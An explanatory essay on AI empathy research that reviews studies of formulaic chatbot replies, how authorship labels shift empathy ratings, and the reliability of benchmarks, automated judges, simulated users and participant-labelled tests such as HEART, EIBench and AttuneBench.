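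The bland reply to the birthday message, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard", opens this way. The better one starts by answering the question about flowers. It also ends by asking what the sister did, whereas the models rarely asked questions. Only 1% to 11% of their replies contained one, depending on the model. The instructions were to write a single reply, which may have discouraged questions, but asking is the obvious way to find out something that isn't in the message.

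A reply can follow this formula and still be specific, because the formula includes paraphrasing, and a good paraphrase can pick out the exact detail that hurt. Gueorguieva and colleagues say the replies are like clichés, which readers notice only after seeing several, and not like an automated voicemail message. They also suggest that people like the replies because of the formula, but this is still a hypothesis, since the study describes the formula without varying it. A direct test would compare formulaic replies with equally warm ones that depart from the pattern.

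Newer models still follow the formula, though perhaps less closely. In a second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 to 1,000 posts. The same pattern matched 69%, 83% and 60% of the replies, respectively. Nearly all the replies still paraphrased and validated, but only 55% of GPT-4o's gave advice, compared with 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's. A model coded the replies this time, so part of the change could come from the method. *HEART* (2026), which tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among others, also reports that models' replies tended to follow a consistent template.

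The pattern matched only 6% of the human replies in that second study, but the 40% from the first study is a fairer comparison with chatbots. The replies in the second study were popular Reddit comments whose writers hadn't been told to be empathetic, and 68% of them included a story from the writer's own life, which isn't part of the pattern.

### The same words with a different label

Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the basic design, people described a recent emotional experience and then read a reply. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from another person. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Participants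 who suspected that the "person" had used AI gave lower ratings.

The effect in the first of these experiments was 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025) repeated it as a class project with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 participants, and found an effect of 0.47 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). But both of Zhao's groups gave average ratings above 8 out of 10, so even people who believed a machine had answered them found the reply very empathetic.

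The label affects some kinds of empathy more than others. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, one of the studies used separate replies that emphasised understanding the person, sharing their feelings, or wanting to help. Participants rated the replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds higher when they thought a person had written them. People seem much more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them.

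Studies that compare different texts as well as different labels give mixed results. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told raters who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38. Dolan's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* (2026) describes a study in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain showed 84 trainee psychologists excerpts from therapy conversations, first without labels, then with the labels swapped, and finally with the correct ones. The trainees rated the AI excerpts higher in the first round, and whichever excerpts were labelled human higher in the other two. There were only six excerpts, and after two rounds the trainees could probably guess what the study was about. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that people didn't rate text lower when they believed it was AI-generated.

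These results conflict less than they seem to. The models' wording raises ratings by around half a standard deviation, and labelling a reply as AI-written lowers them by a third to a half of one, so small differences between studies could decide whether AI or human replies rate higher. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people how heard they felt after receiving a reply. As Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise the results, AI replies did better overall, believing that AI had written a reply lowered its ratings, and correctly labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard. The drop was smaller among people with a positive view of AI, according to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, so it may shrink as people get used to chatbots.

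### Whom people choose

People can prefer a chatbot's text and still want a person to answer them. Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a human reply they would have to wait for. Many chose to wait because they expected a person to understand them better and care more, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some participants waited just to have a person read their story, without getting a reply.

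The wording of the reply can't have been what attracted that last group. *Empathy as a predictive signal*, a 2026 article, offers a reason by proposing that empathy from a person changes what we expect of them later, including how close and committed they will be. A friend who stays up listening to you is more likely to help you move house, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing to sympathize, and its sympathy doesn't predict that kind of commitment.

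This preference is compatible with Ovsyannikova and colleagues' finding that raters picked GPT-4's reply over a crisis volunteer's 62% of the time even when they knew the source. Those raters were judging which reply better addressed a stranger's experience, whereas Rubin's participants were deciding who should hear about their own experiences.

### What a rating measures

A bystander's rating measures expressed empathy. The bystander can see that a reply is warm and mentions the right events, but has to guess what the sender felt. All the raters in the studies Howcroft and colleagues reviewed were bystanders. Even the patients were rating answers to other people's questions.

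Asking bystanders specifically about understanding doesn't solve the problem, because a reply can score well and still be wrong about the person. In the fourth experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the understanding score covered whether a reply paraphrased the experience, asked about it and expressed understanding.

Empathy ratings depend heavily on how a reply is worded. Lee and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write replies with a very low level of empathy, and these averaged 2.21 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for its ordinary ones. In reply to a post about a heartbroken colleague, for example, it wrote that "she'll get over it". GPT-4 had read the same posts in both cases, so its ability to work out what the posters felt had presumably not changed. Asking for a very high level of empathy made no significant difference to the ratings, which suggests that its ordinary replies were already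 rated about as highly as raters would rate any reply from GPT-4.

A recipient's rating measures perceived empathy. It is better evidence of understanding than a bystander's, because the recipient knows what they felt and may mark down a reply that gets it badly wrong. But a reply can avoid being marked down by staying vague. The label experiments also show that perceived empathy depends partly on things outside the text. The same words get a higher rating when they are labeled as written by a person, even though they show no more understanding.

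Even if 500 raters and the recipient herself gave the bland reply to the birthday message full marks, nobody would have checked whether the model had understood her correctly.

There is a good argument that in many settings it doesn't matter what happens inside the chatbot. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that empathy is an interaction between two parties, so the recipient may benefit regardless. In the study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, AI replies were associated with more hope and less distress. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which talking about their feelings for 25 minutes helped people equally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Someone who can't sleep and wants to vent may need only a patient reply, and the realistic alternative is often no reply. These findings come from single replies or short conversations, so they don't show how understood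 people feel after a month of use.

The argument works better for comfort than for advice. A vague but kind reply can calm someone down without identifying what upset them, but advice based on a misreading can make things worse. In most of the model samples that Gueorguieva and colleagues coded, more than half the replies included advice. For example, the woman with the birthday message may feel understood when she reads "it's okay to take time for yourself", but if she takes it as a reason not to send the flowers, her mother will get nothing from her on Saturday.

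## Can human or automated judges tell an attuned reply from a generic one?

Many different replies could suit the writer of the birthday message, so a computer can't mark them like multiple-choice answers, and someone has to judge them. In most of the rating studies above, judges scored each reply by itself. They can also compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. This avoids the problem that two raters who think equally well of a reply may give it different scores. It might also help expose generic replies, because a bland reply that seems fine alone can look thin beside one that mentions the cousin.

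### From comparisons to ratings

A system that wins 60% of its comparisons may be good, or it may have faced weak opponents. The Elo rating, a method from chess, allows for this. It is a score computed from many head-to-head comparisons, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, A's expected share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

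In *HEART*, a benchmark of emotional support, GPT-5 has a rating of 1611.8 and the best human entry has 1510.0. With equal ratings, each would be expected to win half the time, and a 400-point lead would raise that to about 91%. GPT-5 leads by 101.8 points, so its expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−101.8/400)), which means it should beat the best human entry about 64% of the time.

Chess federations update Elo ratings after each game or event, whereas benchmarks usually fit all the comparisons at once with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each system a strength and predicts winners with the same formula that reward models use for raters' picks. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and centring them on 1500 puts them on the Elo scale. Only differences within one pool of systems are meaningful, so a 1600 on one benchmark can't be compared with a 1600 on another.

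The 64% is also only approximate, because *HEART* weights each comparison by how strongly the judge preferred the winner, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the resulting ratings don't translate directly into win rates. Automated judges preferred GPT-5 in 85.9% of its comparisons, but its rating implies a win rate of only about 66% against an average opponent. The paper also attributes the ratings to human raters in one place and to automated judges in another. The order of the systems is probably more reliable than the gaps between their ratings.

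### People and models in the same conversations

The conversations in *HEART* come from an older collection in which one crowd worker described a problem and another, with brief training, offered support by text. The researchers picked 280 moments when the person seeking help revealed distress or asked for something. For another 20 dialogues, they had a language model rewrite the seeker's messages so that the seeker was hostile from the start or gradually became hostile.

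For each of the 300 dialogues, three people and 16 models each wrote the supporter's next message. The people came from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians. Each reply had to be one to three sentences long, which removes most of the advantage models get from writing more. But the models also had instructions to acknowledge feelings, which may have made their replies more alike.

Human raters then read pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. They chose the one that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, and they saw no rubric. Automated judges compared the replies too, but they did get a rubric, with five dimensions:

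- Human alignment: whether the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person would say.
- Empathic responsiveness: whether it acknowledges and validates the seeker's feelings.
- Attunement: whether it follows the details and emotional signals of this conversation.
- Resonance: whether it helps the conversation forward, for example with a relevant question.
- Task-following: whether it stays safe and within the supporter's role, and addresses what the seeker wants.

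Across the 16 models, human raters preferred the model's reply to a person's in 46.8% of comparisons, preferred the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Results varied widely by model, with eight rated above the best human entry and eight, including Gemini 3 Pro, rated below it. The human entry appears to consist of the top-scoring of the three human replies to each dialogue, which would make it harder to beat than an ordinary person's replies.

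The replies that the original supporters had sent in the live chats received the lowest rating, 1343. Those supporters were typing to someone who was waiting, and a plain or hurried message may have served that person well. The raters were bystanders choosing between polished alternatives, so they couldn't tell whether it had.

On attunement, GPT-5 scored at the 91st percentile and the best human entry at the 51st. If those scores are right, GPT-5's replies were far from generic. But automated judges assigned the scores, and the rubric suggests what they rewarded. Its example of a highly attuned reply mentions that the seeker is stuck at home while friends move on, then adds, "You're not lazy; you're exhausted and discouraged." A judge can confirm that the first part matches the conversation, but the second is a guess about the seeker's feelings. The seeker might be lonely or bored instead.

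People still used a wider range of support strategies. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 strategies and found that people spread theirs more evenly, while the models relied on a few, mainly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. People were also better at reframing a problem, shifting their tone and naming tension in the conversation. This mattered most in the adversarial dialogues. When the seeker was angry or mistrustful, people more often said so openly or set a boundary, whereas models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. Leading models that had beaten the average person on ordinary dialogues only matched the average person on these. The result is tentative because there were only 20 adversarial dialogues and a model wrote the seeker's angry messages. It does fit the earlier suggestion that a system which has learned only to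 sound caring will keep offering sympathy after it has failed to help.

Judging models in conversation also seems to measure something that written tests don't. Across 15 models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with a composite of tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, whereas the original EQ-Bench had a correlation of 0.97 with an academic exam. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same composite score, but their ratings were more than 115 Elo points apart. Some of that difference could reflect manner rather than understanding.

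*HEART*'s lead authors work for Hippocratic AI, a company that makes voice agents for healthcare. Its model, Polaris 4.0, came second, 7.8 points behind GPT-5, and placed first on three of the five dimensions. Hiding the source of each reply protects against raters favouring a company by name, but a developer can still choose dimensions and instructions that suit its product, even unintentionally. The paper also emphasises how quickly Polaris responds, which is a selling point for a voice agent but has no bearing on whether its replies are attuned.

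### How far judges agree

Automated judges are much cheaper than human raters, and they made similar choices over 1,125 comparisons. GPT, Claude and Gemini judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time on average, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (79.5%).

Two judges flipping coins would still agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). It is 0 for coin-flippers and 1 for judges who always agree. If chance agreement is one half, 78.7% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57.

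In ambiguous cases, where the human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because matching the majority is close to guesswork when five people split three to two. More worryingly, when the automated judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies with nothing specific in them. *HEART* gives the example "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough", which is very nearly the same as the bland reply to the birthday message.

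Using several automated judges wouldn't necessarily cancel this bias. Judges from different companies agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people, which suggests that they share some tendencies.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, looked at which questions a judge can answer reliably. Three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and three models rated the support in 200 text conversations about personal problems, using 21 questions from four schemes for assessing empathy. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

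The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowd workers' was 0.33. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the researchers compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's. Gemini still clearly applied the experts' criteria better than the untrained crowd workers did.

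Reliability depended on the question. Experts agreed well (0.69) on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, and Gemini's agreement with them was even higher (0.86). This is easy to judge, since it mostly means spotting questions. Experts agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experience (0.29) or showed understanding through paraphrase (0.43). Gemini's agreement with the experts' median was 0.59 on both, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the experts' own ratings were inconsistent.

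Gemini's agreement with the experts was lowest, at 0.17, on whether the supporter had dismissed the person's emotions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions, and another thought it showed understanding. An assessment of warm chatbots needs to catch replies that dismiss a feeling in a friendly tone.

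For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. The experts' ratings barely matched these (median agreement of 0.11), so an automated judge can imitate experts almost perfectly and still fail to predict whether the recipient felt understood. The crowd workers did better on six of the nine questions, with a median of 0.33, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously.

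### When a judge trains the model

A biased judge does more damage when developers use it for training as well as testing. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated judges already supply rewards in model training. They replace the hurried human raters in RLHF.

Training can magnify a judge's small preference. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of replies to the same message. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives eight replies to the birthday message scores between 0.70 and 0.72. Dividing by the small standard deviation makes this 0.02 difference count as much as a much larger one would. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, ran into this problem when they trained a model for emotional conversations. They fixed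 it by setting a minimum for the standard deviation. Without that minimum, the model's final score dropped from 22.4 to 14.4.

The judges in *HEART* tended to favour warm but unspecific replies in close calls, where people disagree about what would help. A developer who used these judges as a reward would repeatedly push the model towards that style in such cases. If the developer then tested the model with the same judges, its scores would improve, and the developer might not notice that the replies had become more generic. The researchers didn't train a model this way, so this risk is untested.

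### Simulated users

Some researchers replace the judge with a simulated user. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a system in which one language model plays a person in distress and the model under test talks to it. Each simulated person has a personality, backstory, goal and hidden intention. For example, one may want only to vent, while another may want help with a moral dilemma without being lectured.

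After each reply, the simulating model works through how the character would react, updates a mood score, and writes the character's next message to fit the new mood. The final mood score, out of 100, is the tested model's score for that conversation.

The hidden intention supplies a correct answer, which blind ratings lack. If the writer of the birthday message wants a straight answer about flowers, "your feelings are completely valid" should lower her mood, however kind it sounds. A model that notices this and answers the question can still recover. Few other tests check whether a system changes its approach when a warm reply doesn't help.

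Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on 100 conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored highest, with 79.9. The simulated person's mood reached the top of the scale in 51 of its conversations and collapsed in four. GPT-4.1 came second with 68.2. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8, so something in its later training probably made a large difference. The later version may have become better at working out hidden intentions, or it may have acquired a manner that simulated people like. These results are from May 2025, and all the models tested are now old.

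The evidence that SAGE's mood scores are meaningful is mixed. They correlated at 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess helping relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated people, wrote their private thoughts, and then filled in the questionnaire from those thoughts, so the correlation mostly indicates that DeepSeek-V3 was consistent. Zhang and colleagues also had four people read 100 excerpts and predict whether the character's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time. This is a better check, but the four had read the same character description as the simulator, so they could confirm that the reactions suited the character but not whether real people react that way.

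EQ-Bench 3, the successor to the original EQ-Bench, keeps the judge and uses role-play. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, it has 45 scenarios, most with three prewritten user messages. In the role-plays, the tested model must describe what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies, so a judge can see a misreading that a kind reply would have hidden. But because the user's messages are fixed, the user can't object to a bad reply, and the test can't show how the model would respond to an objection.

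EQ-Bench's judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria, including depth of insight and whether each model offered validation or a challenge as the scene required. The leaderboard also shows a warmth score, which doesn't count towards the Elo rating. The benchmark shortens long answers before comparing them, to limit the advantage of length. According to its documentation, relying on a single automated judge may introduce that judge's biases.

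Results depend on how the judge scores. LLM Stats lists only two models, Grok 4.1 Thinking with an Elo rating of 1586 and the standard Grok 4.1 one point behind. Zhu and colleagues report some results from the fuller leaderboard in 2026, by which time the judge was Claude Opus 4.6. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that they had trained for emotional conversation ranked sixth when the judge scored each transcript by itself and 20th by Elo rating. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, scoring each transcript by itself separates the strongest models poorly.

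### Simulators compared with people

The newest of these tests, EIBench, comes from Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University and Alibaba. In its 213 test scenarios, besides comforting people, a model may have to regain trust after its own mistake, build rapport with a stranger, or hold a boundary under pressure. The simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage. Each scenario defines a realistic success, worth 100 points, and a clear failure, worth −100, while no change scores 0. If a user starts with an anger of 80 and success means lowering it to 30, a final anger of 55 earns 50 points.

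Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 23.0, and scored 56.5 on comforting people. But all 15 models scored below zero on holding boundaries, so the simulated user ended up worse off than at the start. Some models refused stiffly and offered little comfort, while others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern. A test that included only distressed people asking for support would not have revealed this weakness.

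Zhu and colleagues ran the test with two simulators, then had people try pairs of models in the same scenarios and choose the better one. The ranks of six of the 15 models show how much the source of the judgement matters:

| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as the user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
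| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator was biased towards its own model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it also played the user, but tenth when Qwen3-Max did. With the self-scored models removed, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. The simulated rankings are therefore good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between the best ones. The human raters seem to have liked the Gemini models partly for phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which present the model as being on the user's side.

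A simulator can also be used to train a model. Zhu and colleagues rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B for improving the simulated user's state, both at each turn and at the end. Its average score rose from −22.4 to 22.4, about level with the best commercial models. It scored 16.6 with the unfamiliar simulator and also improved on SAGE and EQ-Bench 3, so it had learned more than how to satisfy the first simulator. But other language models gave all of these scores, and the self-preference in the table shows how misleading such scores can be.

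Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than the people did. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) similarly criticises simulated help-seekers for rarely resisting advice or holding back information. To address this, it introduces a simulator with adjustable behaviour, trained mainly on posts from online support groups.

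In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another comparison on practical tasks, tests with simulated users overstated AI agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so testers can't correct the error by subtracting the same amount from every score. Emotional conversations could differ from practical tasks in either direction, though ambiguity and frustration probably matter at least as much in them.

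More realistic behaviour would help, but a simulated person still has only the feelings that the scenario and the simulating model supply. A high score is evidence that a model can work out what a consistent character wants and adjust when a reply goes badly. That is part of emotional understanding, and much harder to fake than one warm message. But both models have learned from similar text. If that text links missed invitations with hurt, both models will treat the writer of the birthday message as hurt, and the tested model will score well for consoling her, even if the actual writer meant it when she wrote "It's fine".

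## Can models tell what the person in the conversation feels and wants?

In a simulation, the scenario specifies what the user feels, but when the user is real, only she knows. The user who wrote the birthday message could tell a researcher whether she was hurt and whether she wanted sympathy or just an answer about the flowers, but most studies never ask. Instead, outsiders read a text and label the emotions in it, and the studies treat those labels as the correct answers, or "ground truth". If the outsiders misread her, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

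### How well outsiders read a writer's emotions

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often outsiders agree with a writer about the emotions a post expresses. A group of 123 American social media users submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and labelled each one with emotions from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post.

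One person introduced a pet dove called Toki in a post and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism. If an outsider guesses love and joy, half of the guesses are right (a precision of 1/2), and they cover one of the writer's three emotions (a recall of 1/3). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is 0.4 here.

Li and colleagues computed F1 for each emotion across all the posts and averaged the results. The models scored 0.40. People who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models did better because they found more of the writers' emotions, but their guesses were right no more often than those of people similar to the writer. Yin, Jia and Wakslak also report, in the abstract of *AI can help people feel heard*, that AI was better than people at detecting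 emotions.

Models can beat human strangers at labelling the emotions in a post and still disagree with its writer much of the time. Many of the worst mismatches involved posts with few emotional words, or Reddit comments shown without the surrounding discussion. In others, the writer had chosen "neutral" for a post that sounded emotional. Some of the disagreement may come from how the writers labelled their posts. The posts were up to a year old, some labels looked careless, and the writers were asked what the post expressed, which may differ from what they had felt.

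### How AttuneBench collects its answers

A better method is to ask people about a conversation they have just had. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 American adults, who held 200 conversations with chatbots. The topics were drawn at random from a list of 50 that included debt, pets and breakups. Each conversation was with one of eight models, and participants didn't know which. GPT-4o mini, already an old model, was used in 119 of the conversations.

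*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, a web page about the project, quotes a participant with diagnosed anxiety. The participant was scared by a TikTok comment claiming that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce, because they had started dating their own partner young.

Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation on a standard list of 20 words, such as "proud" and "nervous". While chatting, they could tag any turn with emotions from the same list and rate the intensity of each from 1 to 7. Conversations had to last at least five exchanges, and four in five ended by the sixth.

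The participant then went back over every turn and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, chosen from a set of 36. The questions included whether the reply asked a follow-up question and whether it gave advice before asking anything. The participant answered each one twice, once for what the reply had done and once for what they would have wanted. The person with the TikTok worry, for example, might have recorded that the reply gave advice and that they hadn't wanted any.

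The chatbot then received these preferences and wrote a second reply. The participant wrote a third, borrowing ideas from the other two if they liked, and compared the three in pairs. After the last turn, participants reported what they had been looking for (such as to vent or to think through a decision), how clear their emotions had been, and how well the replies had met their needs. They also rated the chatbot on the abilities in the four-branch model. According to Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, the project collected more than 50,000 labels.

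### How a new model takes the test

A model that takes the test never talks to the participants. It reads each transcript one turn at a time, without seeing what comes later. At each turn, it does the following:

1. It writes its own reply to the participant, which another model, Mistral Large, scores for quality.
2. It predicts which emotions the participant tagged.
3. It predicts the participant's yes-or-no answers, both about what the original reply did and about what they wanted.
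4. It ranks the three replies in the order it thinks the participant preferred, without knowing who wrote which.

At the end, it predicts the participant's final mood and their answers about the whole conversation. Mistral Large's scores don't count towards the overall result, which depends only on the participants' own answers.

The benchmark scores emotion predictions in two ways. F1 gives no credit for guessing "nervous" when the participant chose "jittery". The second score gives partial credit for near misses. It uses published ratings of English words to place each of the 20 words on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). If the guess and the participant's word are a distance d apart, and the two most distant words on the list are d_max apart, the similarity is 1 − d/d_max. An exact match gets 1, and a word a tenth of the maximum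 distance away gets 0.9.

Partial credit makes sense for "nervous" and "jittery", but it can reward a real misunderstanding. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, agitated states, so "scared" would probably get substantial credit when the participant chose "hostile". But appraisal theory links them to quite different judgements, and someone angry with her sister needs a different reply from someone afraid of her.

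The overall score, or composite, is

100(0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E is the average of the two emotion scores. V is the average accuracy on three tasks: describing what the reply did, predicting what the participant wanted, and picking the reply they preferred from each pair. H covers the predictions about the conversation as a whole.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.138 and 0.250 on emotions, which average to an E of 0.194. Its three accuracies were 0.844, 0.774 and 0.637, which average to a V of 0.752. E contributes 24 × 0.194 = 4.7 points to the composite, and V contributes 49 × 0.752 = 36.8 points. The composite was 54.3, so the other 12.8 points came from H, which must have been about 0.47.

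A model that tossed a coin for every question in V would earn about 24.5 points from that part alone, so Opus 4.6's composite score of 54.3 isn't the percentage of questions it got right.

### What the models could predict

Lubrano and colleagues tested 11 models from seven companies. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 in each of the three accuracy columns.

| Model | Composite | Picking the preferred reply | Describing what the reply did | Predicting what the person wanted | Emotions, with partial credit |
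|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | 0.844 | 0.774 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | 0.843 | 0.767 | 0.255 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 53.6 | 0.598 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.263 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.503 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.278 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 0.560 | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.276 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.450 | 0.859 | 0.817 | 0.257 |
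| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.227 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 0.512 | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 0.470 | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.265 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.269 |

The composite scores range only from 50.1 (Grok 4) to 54.3 (Opus 4.6), and about 2.9 points of that 4.2-point gap come from one skill, picking the preferred reply. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* advises readers to look at the separate scores as well as the composite.

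Opus 4.7 picked the preferred reply most accurately (0.646), while three models did worse than a coin flip. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Three replies form three pairs, so τ is the number of pairs the model and the participant ordered the same way, minus the number they ordered differently, divided by three. Five of the 11 models had a negative average, meaning they ordered more pairs opposite to the participants than the same way. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) are barely distinguishable from guessing. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok 4 scored about −0.13, which suggests that they favoured some quality the participants didn't like, perhaps polish or completeness.

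A model might score well here without understanding the participant, by recognising which of the three replies a human wrote and guessing that the participant preferred it. Participants wrote that reply themselves, as an example of what they wanted, so they probably often did prefer it. One could check whether this shortcut works by scoring a simple program that always picks the reply that sounds least like a chatbot.

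All 11 models were better at describing what a reply had done than at predicting what the participant wanted, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because anyone can check whether a reply contained a question, but the text may not reveal whether the person wanted one. The scores for predicting wants, between 0.767 and 0.827, probably overstate how well the models inferred what each participant wanted, because some of the 36 questions have answers that nearly everyone would give. For instance, hardly anybody wants a reply that repeats emotional language to excess, so a model can answer that question correctly from general knowledge about people.

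Opus 4.7 was the best at picking the preferred reply but the worst at predicting which features the participant wanted. Mistral Large was the best at predicting features but close to chance at picking the reply. Across all the conversations, the two scores were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10), although both are supposed to reflect knowledge of what the person wanted. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that these are separate abilities. Alternatively, people may tick one set of features on a checklist and then choose a reply for other reasons.

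The models did worst on emotions. The best F1 score was 0.141, ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, and the differences between models were not statistically significant overall. Partial credit raised the best score only to 0.278. But the word list makes the task unnecessarily hard, since it doesn't include "sad", "hurt", "lonely" or "relieved". The writer of the birthday message would have to choose a word like "upset" or "distressed", and even a model that identified her feelings correctly would have to guess which word she chose.

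People find these predictions hard too. Three outsiders made them for seven of the conversations and got F1 scores of 0.168 to 0.192 on emotions, a little above the models' scores on the full set. At picking the preferred reply, they scored 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, while the models averaged 0.542 on the same conversations. A perceptive stranger may beat most of these models, but seven conversations are too few to be sure. At identifying what participants had been looking for, the outsiders' answers overlapped with the participants' by only 0.07 to 0.19, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.4 on the full set, though the outsiders may have ticked too few options.

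In a smaller test with 25 conversations, the researchers gave the models each participant's initial mood and psychological profile, but most composite scores barely improved. Seeing more of a conversation didn't help either. The models' accuracy at describing replies fell from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last.

### The gap for people with a diagnosis

The models were clearly worse at tracking the emotions of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis. The average score with partial credit was 0.202 for these participants and 0.310 for the others, and all 11 models showed the gap. Pareto, the company behind the benchmark, calls this worrying because misreadings could do these users the most harm.

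This result would be worrying if it held up, but it compares only six people with five. The agreement among 11 models adds little, because they all read the same conversations with the same few people. Three people also supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so if one of them used the emotion tags in an unusual way, that alone could shift a group's average.

Other scores don't show the same disadvantage. The average composite score was slightly higher for people with a diagnosis (52.8, against 51.9), and models described replies more accurately in conversations with people who had anxiety or depression. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the list of emotion words may suit these participants less well, in which case the list, rather than the models' understanding, would explain part of the gap. A study with a few hundred participants and a better list could settle this.

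### How far to trust the participants' answers

Pareto argues that only the participant knows what they felt and what reply they wanted. This is a good reason to ask them, but people can misjudge themselves or give inconsistent answers. By chance, one of the three outsiders had also been a participant, and one of the seven conversations was his own. Weeks later, his preferences between replies matched his earlier ones only 60% of the time. He also gave a different rating of how well the chatbot had met his needs.

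If he is typical, no model could get close to a perfect score. Suppose each choice matches a person's stable preference with probability p. Two choices then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and for this to equal 0.6, p must be about 0.72. A model that knew his stable preferences exactly would be right only about 72% of the time, which makes Opus 4.7's 64.6% look much better. One conversation is very weak evidence for the 72% limit, but asking every participant to repeat some of their answers would give a better estimate.

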